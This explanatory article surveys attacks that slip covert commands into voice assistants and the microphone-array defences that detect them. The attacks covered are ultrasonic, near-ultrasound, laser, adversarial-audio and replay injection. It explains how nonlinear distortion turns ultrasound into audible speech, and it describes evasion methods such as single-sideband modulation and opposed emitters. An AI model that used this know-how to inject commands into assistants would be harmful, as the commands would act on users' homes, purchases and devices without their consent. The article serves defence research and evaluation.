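# Detecting suspicious audio sent to voice assistants with microphone arrays and other sensors, and the delay this adds

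## How a voice assistant hears, and what can be played to it

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home are software that carries out spoken requests. They run on phones, in cars and on smart speakers, which are small household devices with a loudspeaker, several microphones and a network connection. Microphones respond to any sound that reaches them, and to a few things that are not sound, so an assistant can act on a command that nobody in the room spoke. Most of the foundational studies on detecting such commands date from 2017 to 2024. Some compare the recordings from a device's different microphones, and others add a second sensor such as a radar or a camera. Every check takes time, so the user may notice a slower reply.

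How much harm a false command can do depends on what the assistant has permission to do, which by 2026 is a lot. Amazon (2026) offers all its US customers Alexa+, a version of Alexa that runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It orders takeaway food, books rides and schedules home repairs. Amazon's running list of features also includes buying groceries and gifts and sending emails by voice, changing the thermostat, and routines, which are actions that run on a schedule or a trigger, such as closing the garage door on rainy evenings. Child profiles cannot buy anything by voice. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, an owner who has set up voice recognition on Apple's HomePod speaker can use it to send and read messages, make phone calls and control secure accessories.

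Companies are also working to make these assistants faster, and a security check that adds delay works against that effort. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google finished rolling out speed improvements for common smart-home commands in November 2026. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, from October, mentions users frustrated by lag in Alexa+.

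### One command, from the air to the action

Suppose someone says "Alexa, order more coffee" from across a kitchen. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early study of inaudible commands, divides the assistant's handling of such a command into capture, recognition and execution.

Most voice assistants use MEMS microphones, tiny mechanical parts on a chip in which a flexible membrane sits next to a fixed plate with holes in it. The pressure of a sound wave bends the membrane, which changes the electrical capacitance between membrane and plate and produces a varying voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kHz, and a converter measures the remaining signal, typically 44,100 times a second. Each microphone produces its own stream of numbers, called a channel.

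Software on the device merges the microphone channels into one cleaner signal and continuously compares it with the wake word. Zhang and colleagues noted that, in 2017, an Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from any clear voice, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. The wake word is an imperfect safeguard because other phrases can also wake an assistant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, describe Siri waking up when people nearby said "Are you serious?"

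After a match, recognition starts, often on the company's servers. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, describes the usual steps. The software picks out the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe how its energy is spread across frequencies, with more weight on those that matter for speech. A neural network turns each frame into a set of probabilities, one for every letter, and a decoder searches these for the most likely words. For the spoken word "lock", the network's raw output may look like "llo-ockk", which the decoder turns into "lock".

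In older assistants, the resulting text had to fit a predefined list of commands. Alexa+ accepts much looser phrasing. In one of Amazon's examples, a user says "I'm chilly" and the assistant makes the room warmer. Some newer systems skip the transcript and feed the sound directly to an audio language model. Both changes come late in the chain. Sound still passes first through the membrane, amplifier, filter and converter, where most of the attacks and defences in this field operate.

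### Why there are several microphones

By the time a user's voice crosses the room to a smart speaker, it is weak and mixed with its own reflections from the walls, sound from the television, and any music the device is playing. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to process the audio before it reaches the recogniser by removing reverberation, separating overlapping sources and performing beamforming.

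Beamforming uses differences in arrival time to favour sound from one direction. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if two microphones sit 7 centimetres apart, a voice coming from the side reaches the farther one about 0.2 milliseconds late, or nine samples at the usual sampling rate. Software can shift one channel by nine samples to align the voice, then add the two channels together. This makes the voice stronger, while sounds from other directions stay out of step and partly cancel. The shift that gives the best match also indicates where the person is standing. A single microphone can't do this, because the type used in these devices responds equally to sound from every direction.

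A microphone array is a set of microphones in one device that record at the same time. *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings*, Apple's account of its own array, says the device uses multichannel processing because of echo, reverberation and noise. The HomePod has six microphones, and MacRumors' *Apple Details How HomePod Can Detect 'Hey Siri' From Across a Room* (2018) adds that the system separates people who talk at once and keeps running in the speaker's lowest power state. *Smart speaker design and implementation with biometric authentication* (2022) describes an Alexa speaker built on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer, which uses its array in much the same way, for pickup at five metres or more, beamforming and noise suppression. That speaker also includes biometric authentication, but the array's role is to provide a clean voice signal.

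Security researchers found a second use for the microphones that manufacturers installed for hearing. The small differences between channels that make beamforming possible also contain information about where a sound came from and how it travelled. Array checks are attractive because many homes already have the hardware. But merging the channels discards these differences, so a check that needs them has to run on the device before the merge, or the device has to send every channel to the server. In the Raspberry Pi design, Amazon's servers receive only the processed voice.

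### Five kinds of suspicious input

In a replay attack, someone records a real voice and plays the recording to the assistant through a loudspeaker. The device receives ordinary sound waves, and a bystander hears what sounds like a person giving a command. Speech recognition can transcribe the command because the recording contains all the words. Checking whose voice it is may not help much, since the recording is of the right person's voice.

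Synthetic speech also reaches the device through a loudspeaker, but a computer generates the command, perhaps in an imitation of the owner's voice. A bystander again hears speech, which may sound slightly unnatural. The attacker does not need to record the owner saying the right sentence. Replayed and synthetic voices pose nearly the same problem for a detector that looks for signs of a loudspeaker.

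Adversarial audio also usually comes out of a loudspeaker, but here the bystander and the machine take different things from it. An attacker starts with some sound *x*, such as a song, and looks for a small change *δ* that makes the recogniser *f* output a chosen command *y*. Abdullah and colleagues write this as a search for the *δ* that minimises

loss( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) + *c* · ‖*δ*‖

The first term is small when the recogniser outputs the command, and the second is small when the change is slight. The constant *c* sets how much weight is given to keeping the change slight. A bystander hears the song, perhaps with a faint hiss. Other attacks skip this search and distort a spoken command so that people hear it as noise but the software still recovers the words. *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper about a physical shield for microphones, cites some examples hidden in songs and others hidden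 in a user's own commands.

Room noise and imperfect loudspeakers can wipe out small changes to the audio, and in 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found that examples made by this kind of search almost never carried over from one speech model to another. Relying on that fragility would be a mistake, however, because Li and colleagues describe an attack from the same year that allowed for distortion in the air and kept a success rate of about 90 percent at around six metres.

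Ultrasonic injection sends the command on a carrier wave too high-pitched for people to hear. Sound waves reach the microphone, but a bystander hears nothing until the assistant replies.

Laser injection uses light instead of sound. An attacker shines a laser on the microphone and varies its brightness to follow the waveform of a spoken command, and the microphone's output varies as if a voice had moved the membrane. A bystander hears nothing either, although a visible beam might leave a spot of light. *MetaGuardian* reports a range of more than 100 metres for this attack.

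### How distortion turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasonic injection looks as if it should fail, since devices filter out everything above 20 kHz before they digitise it. The explanation lies in a flaw that comes before the filter. An ideal microphone would produce an output strictly proportional to its input. A real one adds a little distortion, and Zhang and colleagues model it with a squared term:

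output = *A* · *s* + *B* · *s*²

Here *s* is the incoming signal, *A* the ordinary gain, and *B* the much less welcome gain of the distortion. Let *m* be the speech and let the ultrasonic carrier oscillate as cos(*ωt*). The attacker makes the strength of the carrier rise and fall with the speech, so that *s* = (1 + *m*) · cos(*ωt*). Since cos² is equal to ½ plus half a cosine at twice the frequency, the squared term becomes

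*s*² = ½(1 + *m*)² + ½(1 + *m*)² · cos(2*ωt*)

The part with the cosine is ultrasound at about twice the carrier frequency. The other part has no carrier and expands to ½ + *m* + ½*m*². The low-pass filter, working as designed, removes both the original and the doubled ultrasound and leaves a constant, the speech *m*, and the fainter term ½*m*². The rest of the system therefore receives a voice at audible frequencies that was never audible in the room. If *B* were zero, the filter would have removed the whole attack.

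To test the model, Zhang and colleagues sent a single tone on a high-frequency carrier to a MEMS microphone and to an older type of microphone, and found the tone in the output of both. Sources differ on which part causes the distortion that recovers the tone. *MetaGuardian* locates it in the amplifier, but Zhang and colleagues measured at the microphone, ahead of any amplifier, and found the tone there. Both parts probably contribute. This matters for hardware fixes because a filter only helps if it sits before the distortion, and *MetaGuardian* notes that altering commercial microphones is difficult in practice.

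Software cannot simply filter out the injected speech, because by the time it reaches the software it occupies the same frequencies as real speech. Software can look for side effects, though. Abdullah and colleagues expect such attacks to leave artefacts in the signal, and the ½*m*² residue in the algebra above may be one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2017 on seven recognition systems across 16 kinds of device, so their results describe the hardware of that time.

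### Counting a detector's mistakes

Studies report two error rates for a detector. The false acceptance rate is the share of attacks that get through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine commands that the detector refuses. Most detectors score how suspicious a sound is and refuse everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false rejections but lets more attacks through. The table shows these errors for a hypothetical detector that faces 100 attacks and 100 genuine commands.

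| Threshold | Attacks let through (of 100) | Genuine commands refused (of 100) | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6% | 6% |
| Strict | 1 | 18 | 1% | 18% |

At the middle threshold, both rates are 6 percent. This shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes the trade-off in one number, which makes detectors easy to compare. But a product may need to run at a threshold far from the middle one, where two detectors with the same equal error rate can perform quite differently.

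The test set is also split evenly between attacks and genuine commands, while in a home attacks would be far rarer. A household that gives 30 commands a day would have nearly two refused daily at the middle threshold and more than five at the strict one. If there were one attack for every 1,000 genuine commands, the middle threshold would produce about 60 false alarms for each attack it stopped. For an assistant in daily use, the false rejection rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as the share of attacks caught, and accuracy on a balanced test set (94 percent here) is a poor measure of either.

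### Checking the source and checking the content

All five attacks differ from normal use in how the signal was produced or how it arrived, and the defences check for these differences. A loudspeaker shapes sound differently from a mouth, ultrasound fades differently from speech as it crosses a device, and a person who talks moves their face and throat. The defences make almost no use of the command's meaning. A perfect liveness detector (one that decides whether a sound came from a living person or a machine) would accept a burglar in the hallway asking the assistant to open the garage, but would refuse a recording of the owner asking about the weather.

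Recognising whose voice it is, as the HomePod does, is a separate task. The device compares the voice with a stored profile, so it can accept a recording of the right person or reject a live guest. An assistant might reasonably combine a check on the sound's source, a check on the speaker's identity, and a rule about which commands need confirmation.

Some camera-based work also considers what a command means. In *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Guan, Pan and colleagues (2023) propose that a car should refuse the command "stop" when its cameras show a road on which it should keep driving. Their aim is still to detect injected commands, and they use the command's meaning as evidence of where it came from.

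Checks on the source also require a microphone or other sensor that the defender controls. Abdullah and colleagues sort attacks by how the audio reaches the model, and the routes include through the air, over a telephone line and directly as a file. Of the 18 attacks in their 2020 overview, nine had worked only as files, eight had worked through the air, and one had worked over the telephone. A microphone array in the living room cannot help against the nine that worked only as files. It is also of little use for audio language models that accept uploaded clips or streams, which have been attacked too, because the model receives this audio directly rather than through a microphone in a room.

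Assistants themselves can now take commands without speech. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa.com, a completely new way to interact with Alexa+* describes a browser version of the assistant that lets a user adjust the thermostat or unlock the door for a family member. Protection against misuse of this version has to come from the account and its permissions.

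## Telling ultrasound from speech by how it fades across a device's microphones

An injected command crosses the room as ultrasound and becomes speech only inside the microphone. Ultrasound behaves differently from a voice when it meets a solid object. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector of the same name that uses this difference by comparing a command's loudness across a device's microphones. The paper's lead author also led the 2017 DolphinAttack study, which is the source of the distortion model in the previous section.

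### The shadow behind the speaker

A command on a 25 kHz carrier travels through the air at around 25 kHz, whatever words it contains. Sound waves bend around objects much smaller than their wavelength but are blocked by objects much larger than it. A smart speaker is small compared with the wavelength of most speech but large compared with that of ultrasound, so microphones on its far side should receive a voice almost as strongly as those on the near side, but an ultrasonic command much more weakly.

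Each microphone then turns the ultrasound that reaches it into speech, which increases the imbalance between microphones. The recovered speech comes from the squared term, *B* · *s*², so if a microphone in the shadow receives the ultrasound at half the amplitude, it records the command at a quarter of the amplitude. The squaring doubles any difference between two microphones when it is measured in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten in power.

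Wavelength is the speed of sound (343 m/s) divided by frequency. At 500 Hz, well within the range of a voice, the wavelength is 343 / 500 = 0.69 metres, about seven times the width of a speaker 10 cm across. At 25 kHz, the wavelength is 1.4 cm, about a seventh of the speaker's width.

Air also absorbs sound by turning some of its motion into heat, and it absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech. Zhang and colleagues list absorption among the causes of the imbalance, along with the bending of waves and their ordinary weakening with distance. The table compares absorption with wavelength, using absorption values calculated from the formula in the international standard ISO 9613-1 for air at 20 °C and 50 percent humidity.

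| Frequency | Wavelength | Width of a 10 cm body, in wavelengths | Absorption over 10 cm of air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 69 cm | 0.15 | 0.0003 dB |
| 2 kHz | 17 cm | 0.6 | 0.001 dB |
| 16 kHz | 2.1 cm | 4.7 | 0.04 dB |
| 25 kHz | 1.4 cm | 7.3 | 0.07 dB |
| 40 kHz | 0.9 cm | 11.7 | 0.13 dB |

A loss of 0.07 dB is less than 2 percent of the power. Even after the squaring doubles it, the loss would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two microphones. Over the several metres of a long-range attack, absorption weakens the attacker's signal by a few decibels, but by nearly the same amount at every microphone.

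Weakening with distance has a larger effect. If the source is 30 cm from the centre of the speaker, the near side is 25 cm away and the far side 35 cm, so the levels differ by about 3 dB. At 180 cm the difference shrinks to 0.5 dB. But speech weakens with distance too, so this is a poor way to tell it from ultrasound. The shadow must account for nearly all of the useful difference, and a poster abstract on the system by Zhang and Ji also attributes the differences mainly to the device's surface.

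EarArray tested this in a simulation and then with real sound. In the simulation, a 25 kHz wave left almost no energy behind a cylinder 10 cm wide, even from 180 cm away, while a 500 Hz wave surrounded it almost evenly. In the physical test, a small Bluetooth loudspeaker played a 500 Hz tone, and an array of 40 ultrasonic emitters played the same tone on a 25 kHz carrier. The researchers moved each source around five microphones and calculated how much the received power varied between channels. At 30 cm, this variance was 0.17 to 0.5 for the audible tone and 0.65 to 1 for the ultrasonic one. At greater distances the ranges overlapped slightly, at 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.57 to 1.

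An array of ultrasonic emitters produces a narrower beam than a small loudspeaker does, so some of the measured imbalance may come from the beam rather than the shadow. An attacker with a less directional emitter might produce a smaller imbalance than these figures suggest.

### Three numbers and a classifier

EarArray first removes everything outside 50 Hz to 2 kHz. This suits the physics, because even at 2 kHz the wavelength is longer than the device is wide, so ordinary speech in this band still bends around it. The software then discards the silences and works on short windows of speech, 0.4 seconds long in the main tests. For each window it calculates the power *p* in each of the *m* channels, and from these powers and the spectra it derives three features:

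- range = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) − min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ)
- standard deviation = √( (1/*m*) · Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² ), where *p̄* is the average power
- correlation = the Pearson correlation between the spectra of the two channels that differ most in energy

In an invented example, a voice might produce powers of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, with a range of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. An injected command might produce 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, with a range of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.31.

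The correlation is close to 1 when two spectra have the same shape. It probably drops during an attack because background noise makes up more of the signal in the faintest channel. The team compared spectra instead of waveforms because sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, which would make the waveforms look different even for genuine speech.

EarArray classifies commands with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples and leaves as wide a gap as it can on either side. It was trained on audible commands and on injected commands with several carrier frequencies. If EarArray finds an attack, it also reports the direction of the loudest microphone as a rough estimate of where the attack came from. This direction was right at least 97.89 percent of the time in every quadrant around the device.

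### What the EarArray tests measured

Commercial devices did not let the researchers record each microphone separately, so they built two prototypes. One was a cylinder 15 cm tall and 10 cm wide, with one microphone in the centre of its top and four around its side, a more favourable layout than the flat arrays in most commercial speakers. The other was a phone-sized slab with three microphones. A data acquisition card recorded the channels, and the team processed the recordings offline.

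Twenty-five volunteers, all in their twenties, spoke five commands, such as "Turn on airplane mode". This produced 500 voice samples, which is consistent with four phones recording each of 125 utterances. The team played the samples through the Bluetooth loudspeaker as genuine commands and through the ultrasonic emitters as attacks. Nobody spoke to the prototypes directly, so the tests measured whether EarArray can tell audible sound from ultrasound. A replay attack through an ordinary loudspeaker would count as genuine.

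About 99 percent of the decisions were correct. Results did not change noticeably at distances from 30 to 300 cm, and at 300 cm the injected command was too weak to work as an attack. The best result for a single carrier was 99.14 percent at 40 kHz, as expected if shorter waves cast sharper shadows. An obstacle between the emitter and the device lowered accuracy to 97.7 percent at worst, and nearby walls lowered it to 97.8 percent. Accuracy stayed above 96.8 percent on the phone-shaped prototype.

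If the error rate were the same for attacks and genuine commands, a household giving 30 commands a day would have one refused about every three days at 99 percent accuracy and about one every day at 96.8 percent, which is a lot for a defence against a rare attack.

Differences between microphones seem to affect Zhang and colleagues' method, although the team argued that it relies on how sound travels and not on the microphones' characteristics. One of their five microphones had a weaker response than the others, and they blamed it for slightly more false alarms at two angles. A weak microphone's signal is much like that of a microphone in an acoustic shadow, so a product would have to calibrate its microphones against each other, and perhaps recalibrate them as dust and age change them.

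Two emitters playing the same command from opposite sides of the device caused a more serious problem. With both emitters 60 cm away, each one's ultrasound reached the side that the device shielded from the other. Accuracy fell to 91.1 percent, and EarArray detected only 85.7 percent of the attacks.

In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) compared loudness between microphones about 7.3 cm apart, as in the Amazon Echo and Google Home, and found that it reliably separated injected commands from speech. But when they aimed two roughly synchronised ultrasound beams at the device from opposite directions, the differences were similar to those of ordinary speech, and they abandoned the idea. They had attributed the loudness differences for injected commands to absorption in air, but absorption over 7.3 cm is only about 0.1 dB even at 40 kHz, so the shape of the beam or the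 body of the device was probably responsible.

EarArray still caught six in seven attacks that used two emitters on opposite sides of the device, so detecting ultrasound by how it fades works better than Roy and colleagues suggested. The layout may explain this, because microphones halfway between two opposed beams receive weaker sound. The attacker also has to place both emitters at matching distances and find room for equipment on both sides of the target. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only two emitters, and three or four around the device would presumably even out the sound further.

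### Traces of distortion in a single channel

Another approach needs only one microphone and looks for the effects of distortion in the audio instead of the shadow. In the DolphinAttack study, Zhang and colleagues had already trained a support vector machine to recognise injected commands from the recorded sound. Roy and colleagues went further with LipRead, which looks for traces they expected an attacker to have trouble removing.

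LipRead relies on the faint ½*m*² term that distortion leaves alongside the recovered speech *m*. Most of a voice's energy lies in narrow bands around its fundamental frequency and multiples of it. Squaring makes each band interact with itself and produce a copy near zero frequency, where the copies accumulate. A human voice has almost no energy below 50 Hz, so energy there is a warning sign.

Fans and wind also produce sound below 50 Hz, so LipRead checks whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls in step with the voice's fundamental. It also measures whether the waveform's peaks are larger than its troughs, because *m*² is never negative and pushes the signal upwards. LipRead then uses an ellipsoidal boundary in these three measurements to separate attacks from speech.

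An attacker could add low-frequency noise to hide the correlation, but this increases the suspicious energy below 50 Hz. Roy and colleagues tried about 4,000 distorted commands to test this trade-off. Overall, LipRead caught 98 percent of attacks, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. Roy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal proof that attackers could not evade it.

Later work raises doubts about how well these traces carry over between devices. *EarArray* found the lopsided waveform on a Samsung phone but not on two iPhones. In 2025, *MetaGuardian* compared three similar measurements across newer phones and found that they differed by 17, 22 and 81 percent. A score combining the three classified attacks as legitimate on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. Because this score was not LipRead's original classifier, the result tests the features more than the complete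 system. *MetaGuardian* also claims that EarArray carries over poorly between devices, but does not test this.

Attackers may also be able to hide these traces. According to the EarArray team, *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2019) held that all three can be concealed. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) gave a specific method. Ordinary modulation places a copy of the speech on each side of the carrier, but NUIT sends only one copy. The residue then becomes ½(*m*² + *m̂*²), where *m* is the speech and *m̂* is the speech with every frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

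For a steady tone, the two squares add up to a constant, so the distortion vanishes. But the slow changes in the loudness of speech remain in the sum, and LipRead looks for them there. Xia and colleagues found neither low-frequency traces nor extra harmonics in a recording of "Hey Siri" and concluded that the existing detectors fail. However, they compared spectrograms, which are pictures of frequency over time, and did not report running LipRead's classifier on their attack. Their result is a good reason to doubt LipRead, but it doesn't measure how often LipRead fails.

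EarArray has the advantage that an attacker cannot evade it with cleaner modulation, which does not help ultrasound bend around a smart speaker. The attacker has to change the sound field in the room instead.

### Blocking the command

A system that detects attacks also needs a way to respond to alarms, and a false alarm makes the user repeat the command. Some researchers have instead tried to stop the injected speech from forming, so that the assistant can keep listening.

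A defense by He and colleagues uses extra ultrasonic emitters to send out a guard signal that cancels the attack. *MetaGuardian* reports that the method blocks more than 90 percent of attacks but describes the extra hardware as a drawback. Zhang and colleagues objected that constant ultrasound may cause headaches and nausea in people and drive away pets.

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra emitters by using the phone's own loudspeaker, which continuously plays a quiet disturbance on an 18 kHz carrier. Distortion in a microphone combines tones to produce new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. A strong attack carrier at 21 kHz therefore combines with the disturbance to produce noise around 3 kHz, on top of the injected speech. Without an attack, there is no strong carrier to combine with, so the disturbance remains faint and above the range of speech.

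The disturbance is adversarial audio used for defence. Liu and colleagues searched for a signal that would make a speech recogniser get more than 70 percent of the characters wrong, whatever the command, its starting time or the attacker's carrier frequency. The disturbance blocked more than 98 percent of three kinds of ultrasonic attack from 50 cm away, and the phones still responded to normal spoken wake phrases.

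The simple tone-based explanation does not cover every carrier frequency. A 40 kHz carrier differs from the 18 kHz tone by 22 kHz, a frequency the microphone's filter should mostly remove. Liu and colleagues still reported success above 98 percent at all the carrier frequencies they tried, so some other interaction may help. The objection to constant emission also applies here, particularly since some younger people can hear sound near 18 kHz.

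*MetaGuardian* needs no power or software. It is a 3D-printed resin cover whose small cavities absorb ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. A cavity resonates at the frequency

*f* = *v* / (4(*h* + *r*))

where *v* is the speed of sound, *h* the depth of the cavity and *r* the radius of its neck. If depth and radius add up to 3.4 mm, the cavity resonates at about 25 kHz. A cavity normally affects a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. By placing the cavities in a line, just 0.1 mm apart, the designers made them interact and widened each band, so that three were enough. The squaring in the microphone helps as well, because weakening the ultrasound weakens the recovered command even more.

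In a laboratory, the cover stopped every ultrasonic attack on nine devices at the longest ranges reported for those attacks, and more than 93 percent from half a metre. The devices still recognised all the test commands from 20 volunteers. A separate coiled passage amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, which disrupted more than 97 percent of the adversarial audio attacks at close range. The opaque resin blocks laser light.

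The designers acknowledge that the cover is bulky, that its bands are fixed, and that it may interfere with features that use ultrasound to detect gestures or nearby objects. On a smart speaker, each microphone also needs its own cover.

A microphone with very little distortion would be a more fundamental solution, and the iPhone 6 Plus came close to having one. Xia and colleagues found that it resisted ultrasonic commands because its amplifier had low gain. But it also failed to respond to a soft voice from two metres away, while later iPhones responded from more than five.

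### Lower carriers and other routes

NUIT uses frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce and most adults cannot hear. An attacker can hide the signal in a video, a website or an app and needs no special equipment near the victim.

EarArray's physical premise largely holds at these lower frequencies. At 16 kHz the wavelength is 2.1 cm, about a fifth of the width of a 10 cm smart speaker, so the speaker should still cast an acoustic shadow when a television plays a near-ultrasound command, though a weaker one than at 25 or 40 kHz. Xia and colleagues list EarArray as robust against evasion, and their main objection is that many devices lack the microphones it needs. They did not test it, and the lowest carrier frequency in the EarArray tests was 25 kHz.

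The choice of loudspeakers may be a bigger problem than the frequency. Xia and colleagues also attacked phones and smart speakers through the audio systems of two cars. Car loudspeakers usually surround the listener, so several playing the same signal could fill in each other's acoustic shadows, like the two emitters that EarArray had trouble with. Stereo televisions and surround-sound systems might do the same, and the attacker wouldn't have to place anything in the room.

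In another version of NUIT, a device's own loudspeaker plays the command to its microphones. The device then has no near and far side of the kind EarArray relies on, and the balance between channels depends on where the manufacturer put the loudspeaker and microphones. On a phone, one microphone might receive far more of the sound than the others and trigger the detector. A smart speaker with a central loudspeaker and a ring of microphones could receive the command quite evenly. Siri turns down the loudspeaker about 0.8 seconds after the wake phrase, so the rest of the command has to fit into that time.

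A single microphone can also pick up near-ultrasound. The low-pass filter removes a carrier at 25 kHz but lets through much of a signal between 16 and 20 kHz. Xia and colleagues proposed squaring this high band and checking whether the result matches the speech below it. The method made no mistakes in a simulation with 300 recordings on one iPhone, 200 of them attacks. All the genuine commands came from a person 5 cm away, so the test doesn't show how well the method works at greater distances or with household noise.

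Ultrasound can also arrive through a table. Liu and colleagues attached a small transmitter to the underside of a table and woke the assistants on six phones with median success rates above 89.8 percent. The vibrations spread through the tabletop and enter the air close to the phone, so the shadow may differ considerably from that of a source across the room. Zhang and colleagues suggested detecting table-borne commands by monitoring high frequencies, but did not test EarArray against them.

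## Telling a living speaker from a loudspeaker with a microphone array

EarArray would accept a recording of the owner's voice, because a loudspeaker playing it produces ordinary audible sound. Detecting this replay attack requires liveness detection, which, unlike speaker recognition, should reject the recording but accept a stranger's live voice.

The detectors in this section need only microphones. They rely on differences between a mouth, which changes shape during speech and sits in a head, and a loudspeaker, which usually has a vibrating diaphragm in a rigid case.

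### What one microphone can tell

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) looks for traces of a loudspeaker in a single channel. In one example of a live voice, about 70 percent of the power lay below 1 kHz. When a smartphone's loudspeaker played speech, the same share was spread up to about 4 kHz. Better loudspeakers came closer to the live pattern but produced fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than live voices did. Void describes these patterns with 97 numbers, which a support vector machine uses to classify speech as live or replayed.

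Void had an equal error rate of 0.3 percent on the team's own recordings, from 120 people and 15 playback devices, and 11.6 percent on a public collection with 26 playback devices, some of them studio equipment. The better loudspeakers probably explain part of the gap, and the greater variety of rooms and recording devices may explain some of the rest.

The room alters the source's spectrum before it reaches the microphone, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others depending on the walls, the furniture and the position of the device. An attacker can alter the spectrum too. When Ahmed and colleagues used an equaliser to adjust the frequency bands that Void examines, Void caught 86.3 percent of the attacks. It caught 90.2 percent of synthetic voices.

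### Two microphones on a phone

A second microphone adds information about the shape of the sound source. VoiceLive, an early system for phones, relies on the different places where people form speech sounds. An "s" forms near the teeth and a "k" near the back of the mouth, so the difference between their arrival times at the phone's two microphones changes from sound to sound. A loudspeaker produces both sounds from the same diaphragm, so the difference stays about the same.

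This only works at close range. With microphones 15 cm apart and a source 2 metres away, moving the source 1 cm sideways changes the difference between the two path lengths by only 0.75 mm. Sound travels that far in about a tenth of the time between samples at 48 kHz. A small movement of the user's head would have a greater effect.

CaField compares loudness instead of timing. Yan, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Catcher in the Field*, started from the observation that every real sound source is directional. Sound leaves different parts of the source at the same time, and these waves strengthen each other in some directions and partly cancel in others. The pattern depends on the size of the source and on the wavelength. CaField samples it at two points and calculates

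fieldprint = log( *y*₁(*f*) / *y*₂(*f*) )

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the strengths of the two channels at frequency *f*. Both channels contain the same words at the same volume, so the division largely removes these and leaves the difference in direction.

Yan and colleagues tested CaField with 20 people and eight loudspeakers. The participants held the phone next to the ear or in front of the chest. According to the project page by Yan, Long and Ji, the false acceptance rate was 0.82 percent and the false rejection rate 0.97 percent.

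The division also preserves any difference between the two paths, so the fieldprint changes if the user turns or the phone moves, even though the speaker is the same. Yang, Cui and Zheng, in *VoShield* (2023), retested CaField's method on recordings made half a metre from an array, with no fixed grip or posture. It still caught 91.7 percent of the attacks but refused 28 percent of the genuine commands. They blamed head movements and changes of direction. CaField's method competes with their own system and was not built for these conditions, but a smart speaker has to work in them.

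### How ArrayID combines the channels

ArrayID tries to remove the dependence on position by using a whole ring of microphones. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, describe the system, which they first presented at a security conference in 2022. Its main measurement is the array fingerprint, a measure of how the spectrum of one sound varies across the channels. ArrayID calculates it in five steps:

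1. It converts each channel into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's strength at each frequency and moment, using windows of about 21 milliseconds. It keeps only frequencies below 5 kHz.
2. It divides each spectrogram into a grid of 100 frequency bands by 20 time slots and adds up the strengths within each cell.
3. For each cell, it calculates the standard deviation across the channels. The result is a single grid that shows where the microphones disagree.
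4. It averages this grid over time, because the values change from one speech sound to the next. This leaves 100 numbers, one for each frequency band.
5. It smooths and normalises these numbers, then reduces them to 40.

ArrayID uses two sets of features besides the fingerprint. The first describes how energy is distributed below 1 kHz and how much this differs between channels. The second contains linear prediction cepstral coefficients, which summarise the shape of a spectrum in a few numbers. ArrayID takes these coefficients from the microphone nearest the source and the one opposite it. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, uses all the features to classify the command as live or replayed.

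### Why the angle drops out on a ring

Meng and colleagues argued that the fingerprint should stay stable as people move, because the spread of distances from the source to the microphones hardly changes. A short calculation confirms this. Let the ring have radius *r*, let its centre be at distance *L* from the source, and let *φ*ₖ be the angle between microphone *k* and the direction of the source. If *L* is much larger than *r*, the distance to each microphone is

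*d*ₖ ≈ *L* − *r* · cos *φ*ₖ

The cosines of evenly spaced angles add up to zero, so the average distance is *L*. The squared deviation from this average is

*r*² · cos² *φ*ₖ = ½*r*² + ½*r*² · cos 2*φ*ₖ

With three or more evenly spaced microphones, the cosines of the doubled angles also add up to zero. The average squared deviation is therefore ½*r*², and the standard deviation of the distances is

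*σ* = *r* / √2

The result does not depend on the distance or the angle. With two microphones on opposite sides, the doubled angles are equal, so their cosines do not cancel. The spread then ranges from zero, when the source is equally far from both microphones, to *r*, when the source and both microphones are in line.

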